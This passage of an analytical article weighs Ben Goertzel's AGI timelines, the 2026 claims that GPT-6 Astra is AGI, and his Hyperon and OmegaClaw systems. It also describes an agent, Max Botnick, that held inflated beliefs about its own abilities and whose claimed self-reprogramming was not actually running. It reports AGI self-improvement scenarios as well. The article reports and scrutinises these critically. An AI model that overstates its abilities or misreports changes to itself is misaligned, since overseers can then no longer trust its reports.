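Goertzel bases his prediction mainly on an extrapolation by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* plotted the growth of computing power. Goertzel told Shapira that Kurzweil expected a desktop computer or a single server to match the capability of a human brain by 2029, and assumed that software would catch up.

That assumption matters most, because even a fast enough computer needs the right software to be intelligent. Goertzel agrees that scale alone is insufficient, but he argues that it helps researchers develop that software. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, that when he taught neural networks in the mid-1990s, training one with about 35 neurons took three hours on a fast workstation. Researchers had sound ideas but could not run enough experiments to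 refine them. He had a similar problem with genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions over many generations. He could work out from theory how large a population he needed, but it was always orders of magnitude larger than his computers could handle.

This makes it plausible that older methods will improve with better computers, as neural networks did, but it doesn't explain why they should reach human level in the same year as the hardware. Goertzel himself said in Panama that AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something".

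The ten years Goertzel gave in his talk from about 2007 ran out around 2017, but he told Shapira that humanity had not really tried until the shock of ChatGPT led governments and companies to spend heavily. The forecast depended on humanity really trying, so it was never tested. If the ten years are counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they end in late 2032, at the late end of his current range.

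Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known in 2005 that people would try exactly hard enough to reach AGI in 2029. Goertzel answered that the historical curves already reflected how people invest, since they put serious money into a technology only after it has proved itself. That is a fair description of past booms, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any level of effort. It is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's belief that a determined effort could have brought AGI years earlier.

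His two other grounds in Panama were his own work on Hyperon and the rapid improvement of LLMs, which had made the world aware of AI's potential.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Kurzweil put the singularity, when a laptop would be more intelligent than the whole human species, in 2045. Goertzel thinks a human-level AGI would bring the singularity sooner by improving itself. In the debate with Shapira, he expected a massive increase in capability within six to 12 months of human-level AGI, less than the "few years" he had allowed in Panama.

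He reasoned that today's software is wasteful, so an AGI could make itself ten to a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its own code. After another year or two, adjustments to chip factories might bring a further hundredfold gain, making the system 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient overall. He thought the AGI would probably be cautious about altering its own mind; otherwise, he said, the process might take a week.

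Goertzel's timeline depends heavily on this self-improvement. He said in Panama, as Felton quotes him, that a single computer might match one human brain by 2029 or 2030 and all of human society 10 to 15 years later. If matching society means matching eight billion brains, that takes about 33 doublings of computing power, or one every three and a half to five and a half months. At the ordinary pace of chip progress, one doubling every two years, it would take 66 years, so an AGI would have to speed that progress up. It would also have to use the extra speed to produce better ideas, because a program that runs a thousand times faster just does more of what it could already do.

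### Short dates without faith in LLMs

Goertzel can consistently doubt LLMs and expect AGI soon, because his doubt concerns one architecture, while his dates assume that cheaper computing will help many. He told Koetsier that transformers might make up 20% of the eventual AGI, "not 90%" but more than 1%. They could answer questions for a young AGI system and help it decide what to focus on. The excitement over ChatGPT had also made it much easier for people working on logic or evolutionary learning to raise money.

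Goertzel also relies partly on LLMs in arguing for a rapid takeoff. In the debate with Shapira, he pointed to how good they already were at mathematics, programming and engineering. As they improve at such work, his case for short dates gets stronger, but it becomes harder to insist that AGI must have something other than LLMs at its centre.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, shares Goertzel's doubts about them but disagrees with his dates for AGI. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought scaling had reached diminishing returns, and he welcomed a revival of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. Goertzel is working on such a combination. He told Shapira that the ideas missing from LLMs already exist in the history of AI and mainly need to be integrated in the right way. If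 he is right, the remaining work is largely engineering, which can go quickly when money is plentiful. If some of the ideas have yet to be discovered, nobody can predict from the growth in computing power when they will be found.

Goertzel's and Marcus's forecasts conflict less than their reputations suggest. AGI arriving in 2028 would be consistent with both Goertzel's best guess from January 2026 and Marcus's prediction.

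Goertzel's dates are no longer unusual. Al-Sibai reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg reaffirmed in 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is close to what Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show that autumn. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two other forecasters' odds of a more demanding event, an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

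### His nine predictions for 2026

Most of the forecasts in the January article run only to the end of the year, so they test Goertzel's judgment sooner. His best forecast was about mathematics. He expected AI to contribute to problems that had defeated people for decades, "possibly including progress" on the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November exceeded that forecast because both were full solutions.

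Goertzel got the event right, but his January article credits the coming breakthroughs to "AI" without naming an architecture, and his thesis depends on which architecture produces them.

He also predicted assistants with long-term memory that would learn a user's goals over time and act on them. This prediction came partly true, because agents could complete long projects and carry some information between sessions.

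His forecast for robots looks too optimistic. He expected humanoids that could move through homes and offices without confusion and reliably fetch items or open doors, though he ruled out a robot butler in every home. Marcus had instead predicted that home robots would be "all demo and very little product". In late November 2026, Erdil was still forecasting that in 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This suggests that dependable household robots had not arrived, though it isn't conclusive, because folding laundry is harder than opening a door.

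Five of the predictions are too loosely worded to score with much confidence. They cover original art, trustworthy analysis of business data, long-form animation, help with running organisations, and translation for neglected languages. Goertzel did not say what would count as "genuine novelty" in art or "real progress" in translation. For animation, he predicted that the eight-second limit on video clips would "shatter", but he cared more about narrative flow, which is a matter of taste.

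The last prediction was that AGI itself was possible but not probable in 2026. Whether it came true depends on how one interprets the September announcements.

### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of that month. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." It was his second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot titled its article *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

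Goertzel's AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, to ten tasks listed by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society wrote that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of these measures. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

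Astra's results were also uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark but 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra nearly mastered ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in one set-up, but ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age.

The society's most useful point is that a company may own models that together cover a wide range of human abilities without any one of them being a general system. For example, Astra formalised and checked the Navier–Stokes proof after a more capable internal OpenAI model had produced it.

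Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester quotes him in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* and replies that critics keep raising the standard for AGI, and that several of Marcus's own tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That objection is weaker against Goertzel, who in 2023 set his standard as matching people on every major dimension, before these systems came near it.

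By that standard AGI had not arrived by December 2026. The leading systems still did not learn continually by updating their weights, and their control of robots remained erratic. Their effect on employment would not change his verdict, since he told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that LLMs could take over perhaps 95% of human jobs without having the fundamental creativity AGI requires. In his post of 14 September, eight days after Huang's announcement, Goertzel treated AGI as near but not yet achieved.

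Goertzel's theory of takeoff gives a way to check Huang's claim later. If Astra was a human-level AGI, Goertzel would expect a massive further jump in capability between about March and September 2027.

### What would count as a hit or a miss

All his predictions since 2023 could still come true, though 2026, to which he gave an outside chance, has under four weeks left. His best guess from January will be wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028. The ranges he gave in early 2024 run from early 2027 to early 2032, so they could still prove right after that. The OpenBGI post is harder to prove wrong, because its shorter timescale ends around November 2027 but he allowed for a wait until about May 2030.

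On The Jim Rutt Show, Goertzel gave a 60% chance that AGI would arrive by November 2028. One outcome cannot prove that forecast right or wrong, but the forecast can be scored. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Goertzel would score 0.16 if AGI arrives in time and 0.36 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way, so he would do better than that by 0.09 or worse by 0.11.

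For Goertzel's dates to be clearly right, a single system would have to match capable people across the full range of tasks, including learning a job over months and handling unfamiliar physical surroundings. Another record on a mathematics benchmark would not be enough. If an LLM-centred system meets this standard in 2028, he will have been right about the date, but his thesis about how AGI would be built will have been wrong.

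## Has his own route to AGI delivered?

Goertzel has a direct stake in the answer. He founded SingularityNET in 2017 and still leads it, along with the foundation behind Hyperon. In 2026 he was seeking capital and partners for OpenBGI, whose commercial arm would deploy AGI technology in fields such as medicine and robotics. He told Shapira that he would gladly double the speed of everyone's AI research, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway". If investors and customers conclude that LLMs will not reach AGI, his own organisations stand to gain. This is a reason to look for outside confirmation of what he reports about his own system, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

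Hyperon's ancestry goes back to the late 1990s, when Goertzel's company Webmind tried to run pattern-recognising agents across the internet. A successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, gathered its knowledge in one store, and in 2008 large parts of it became the open-source project OpenCog. By about 2020 OpenCog's developers found it too slow and too hard to use, so they began again almost from scratch. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe the result in *OpenCog Hyperon*.

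### A store of knowledge that programs can rewrite

Hyperon is built around the Atomspace, a network that holds facts and procedures. Its links can join any number of points, not just two as in an ordinary network, and can also point to other links. This lets the Atomspace represent a statement about a statement, such as "Ann doubts that Fritz is a frog". Points and links are both called Atoms and can carry labels such as a type, a probability or a measure of importance.

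The team designed a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are themselves part of this network. A MeTTa program finds entries that match a pattern, then adds, removes or rewrites entries, including its own instructions. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, contrasts it with Python, whose code a system can run but cannot reason about as knowledge. Coding agents have since weakened that contrast by routinely reading and rewriting Python.

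Several methods share the store:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws uncertain conclusions. Suppose an animal is a frog with probability 0.9, and that frogs are green with probability 0.8 and other animals with probability 0.3. In the simplest treatment, the chance that the animal is green is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75.
- Evolutionary learning breeds new pieces of network and keeps those that best meet a given criterion.
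- Economic Attention Allocation (ECAN) spreads importance scores along the links. Atoms whose short-term score passes a threshold make up the system's working memory.

The design depends on these methods helping one another, which Goertzel and his colleagues call "cognitive synergy". When one method gets stuck, it should translate its half-finished work into a form that another can use.

An LLM connects to Hyperon through a "neural Atomspace", a wrapper that lets MeTTa programs query a neural network much as they query the main store. The wrapper translates formal patterns to and from either ordinary language or the network's internal activity. A single Hyperon system could have many of these neural "lobes".

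Potapov uses chess to explain why he wants a shared store. An LLM can pass a game to a chess program, but he argues that it cannot get the program to checkmate with a rook, or to play two boards by moving the same type of piece on both, because the LLM has no access to the position or the program's reasoning. This was a fair criticism of the 2023 plugins. A coding agent can now write a program that gets ranked moves for both boards and picks the best matching pair. The example therefore no longer shows that the parts need a shared Atomspace, though harder cases might.

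### One query, from text to text

The Hyperon paper shows how the inference works with a small program about a frog called Fritz. A user could type that Fritz croaks and eats flies, that anything that does both is a frog, and that frogs are green, and then ask whether Fritz is green.

An LLM turns the statements into two facts about Fritz and two general rules, and the question into the expression `(green Fritz)`. MeTTa's interpreter applies the rule that frogs are green and replaces the expression with `(frog Fritz)`. The other rule turns this into two conditions, that Fritz croaks and that he eats flies. Both are stored as facts, so the answer is `True`, and the LLM puts it into a sentence. Developers could also add the conclusion to the LLM's training data, so that a later version would tend to give the answer without the inference.

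The same rules can answer who is green, because the interpreter can search for a value that makes the expression true. If the user asks about Sam and the store has no facts about Sam, the interpreter stops at the two unmet conditions and returns the facts it is missing, whereas an LLM might guess.

This example leaves out the hardest part, the translation. Not all frogs are green, and "green" can also mean inexperienced. If the LLM gets the meaning wrong, the mistake will carry through the logic to the conclusion. Potapov calls this kind of brittleness one of Hyperon's two main challenges. The other is making the store as large as the body of information LLMs absorb. In 2023 a prototype of the distributed Atomspace held 300 million Atoms on five servers, while leading LLMs trained on trillions of tokens. Atoms and tokens aren't directly comparable, but the project was clearly still far from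 that scale.

### The "baby AGI" of early 2025

In February 2024 Goertzel said that an early prototype, a "baby AGI", could be running in early 2025. The phrase fits the plan in the Hyperon paper, in which the system learns partly by itself and partly from human teachers. A baby AGI in that sense would have the main parts of the architecture working together but would still have most things to learn. (BabyAGI was also the name of an unrelated LLM agent from 2023.)

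By that standard the forecast failed. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that his team had spent the previous three years building scalable infrastructure, which "now basically works", and that the team was partway through moving decades of AGI prototypes onto it. So most of the work in 2024 and 2025 had gone into infrastructure.

On a looser reading, any working agent that uses some of Hyperon would count, and the forecast was about a year late. That agent is OmegaClaw, whose code the team put on GitHub in 2026. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the first product of the Hyperon project that an ordinary person can chat with. A public version called Oma runs on Telegram. Goertzel says that OmegaClaw is not an AGI.

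His team has a second project, FabricPC, which trains neural networks by predictive coding instead of backpropagation. In predictive coding, each part of a network predicts activity elsewhere in the network and adjusts to reduce the error. In his recruiting post for OpenBGI, Goertzel calls the method stronger for continual learning but gives no measurements.

### Which part runs OmegaClaw?

OmegaClaw began as a reworking of OpenClaw, a popular program that runs an LLM in a loop and gives it tools. Goertzel liked the idea but thought the code was "a horrible mess", so he challenged Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, to write a better version in MeTTa. Its core, about 200 lines long, receives messages, chooses skills such as web search, runs them and records what happened.

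The documentation describes the LLM as directing the agent. According to the Fetch.ai guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the agent passes reasoning tasks to PLN and a second logic engine, "orchestrated by the LLM". The loop puts a list of the available skills into the LLM's prompt, along with up to 30,000 characters of history and up to 50,000 characters of results from skills it has used. According to the instructions in ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core*, users choose an LLM provider before they start the program, and the default is Anthropic's Claude.

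After the AGI-26 conference in 2026, Goertzel confirmed this in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post about using AI agents to build better ones. He says he and his colleagues are moving control "step by step" from the LLM to the Atomspace. An LLM therefore still directed most of what OmegaClaw did, which makes the 2026 version LLM-centred by his own 2023 definition.

The best argument for calling Hyperon the hub is its memory, because the Atomspace records what the agent did and why. Goertzel told Shapira that this gives OmegaClaw a sense of itself that OpenClaw lacks, because OpenClaw's memory is based on embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that help software find passages with similar meanings. But OmegaClaw's settings show that it uses them for memory too.

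Potapov wrote in the Hyperon paper that connecting existing LLMs to a knowledge graph and a reasoning system, especially through prompts, is arguably not enough for human-level AGI. OmegaClaw is largely a system of that kind, so even a very good result from it would be weak evidence for the full Hyperon design.

### A conversation in place of a benchmark

Goertzel's most detailed evidence for OmegaClaw is a conversation with its first agent, Max Botnick. With help from several LLMs, Goertzel had written a mathematical paper arguing that honesty usually benefits sufficiently intelligent agents. Max objected that an agent cannot correct a false belief it cannot detect. It cited an earlier incident in which a colleague found that Max held inflated beliefs about its abilities, which Max's own audit had missed.

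Goertzel accepted the objection and added scheduled audits, which run whether or not the agent suspects a problem. In the revised theorem, θ is the share of hidden errors that these audits expose. If θ is zero, no penalty for dishonesty helps, because the agent cannot see what to correct.

The objection was good, but Max's account of the incident is inconsistent. It first wrote that five of its seven beliefs were inflated and that the colleague's challenge had exposed them. It later wrote that the colleague had caught two of seven, and gave θ as 0.286. The share of errors exposed is 1 if the colleague exposed all five, or 0.4 if he exposed two. Goertzel nevertheless presents 0.286 as an estimate grounded in the agent's experience. He also says in his subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly", but Max reported that the new audits were not yet running in its continuous loop.

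It is also unclear which component was responsible. The stored record supplied the incident, but the LLM may have supplied the objection, since LLMs are good at criticising mathematical arguments. To find out, someone would have to give the same LLM the same record without the symbolic layer.

There appears to be no published result comparing Hyperon with an LLM system on a shared task. Goertzel wrote after AGI-26 that his team did not yet have tests for measuring its own progress. The team was planning ten environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory, because he distrusts single scores and thinks developers learn to game benchmarks. He also said that "one impressive demonstration" would not be enough, which is a sensible standard, and the conversation with Max does not meet it.

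His distrust of benchmarks is reasonable, but an existing one could still test the narrower question of whether Hyperon improves an LLM. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. That gain required no Atomspace, so a fair trial of OmegaClaw would need to compare the same LLM by itself, with ordinary memory and with Hyperon. Only an advantage over the version with ordinary memory would be evidence for Hyperon's symbolic machinery.

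Even that would test Hyperon only as an addition to an LLM. Goertzel's larger claim is that, with the same resources, a system built around Hyperon will generalise better than one built around an LLM. Nobody can test that claim until a system built around Hyperon exists.

### Money, scale and late rewards

Goertzel blames the delay partly on money, which was scarce until ChatGPT appeared and then went mostly to LLMs. In the Hyperon paper he jokes that if he had thought of building a decentralised currency in the 1990s, he would have been Satoshi, the inventor of Bitcoin, and "Hyperon would be a far better funded project". The funding gap is real and helps explain why rebuilding the infrastructure took three years. But it does not explain why OmegaClaw lacks a comparison, which would need little more than a benchmark and access to an LLM. A better excuse is that the agent was only months old.

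His second explanation is that his systems lacked computing power. Webmind needed more than the 1990s could offer, and OpenCog ran far more slowly than modern neural networks. Neural networks are a good precedent, since they also needed faster computers, but they produced useful results long before those computers existed and were reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s. Hyperon's supporters need comparable small-scale successes to show that a lack of computing power is holding it back.

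The third explanation is that the design produces its big reward only late. In his recruiting post, Goertzel says that an architecture with many parts brings that reward only when all of them work together, which makes it a poor fit for investors who want quick returns. By that explanation alone, decades of modest results would be no evidence against him. He has since given a more testable account in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, where he writes that a good component should improve many measurements as soon as it joins the system, even if the largest gains come later. If so, Hyperon should show some benefit well before it is complete.

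He plans to add one mechanism at a time, compare the new system with the old one under matched conditions, and keep the mechanism only if it helps. With three mechanisms, the team could test all eight combinations, including the one with none. With the 20 he mentions as an example, there would be more than a million combinations, too many to test, so the order in which the team adds mechanisms will matter. He wants groups of OmegaClaw agents to do most of the coding and testing. LLMs would then help build the system he proposes to replace them with, so better LLMs could speed up his project even if he is right about their limits.

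Goertzel calls this a hypothesis and accepts that the process could stall or that the mechanisms might not reinforce one another. He still expected a "striking explosion in traction and capability" over the next three, six or twelve months. The twelve-month period ends in 2027.
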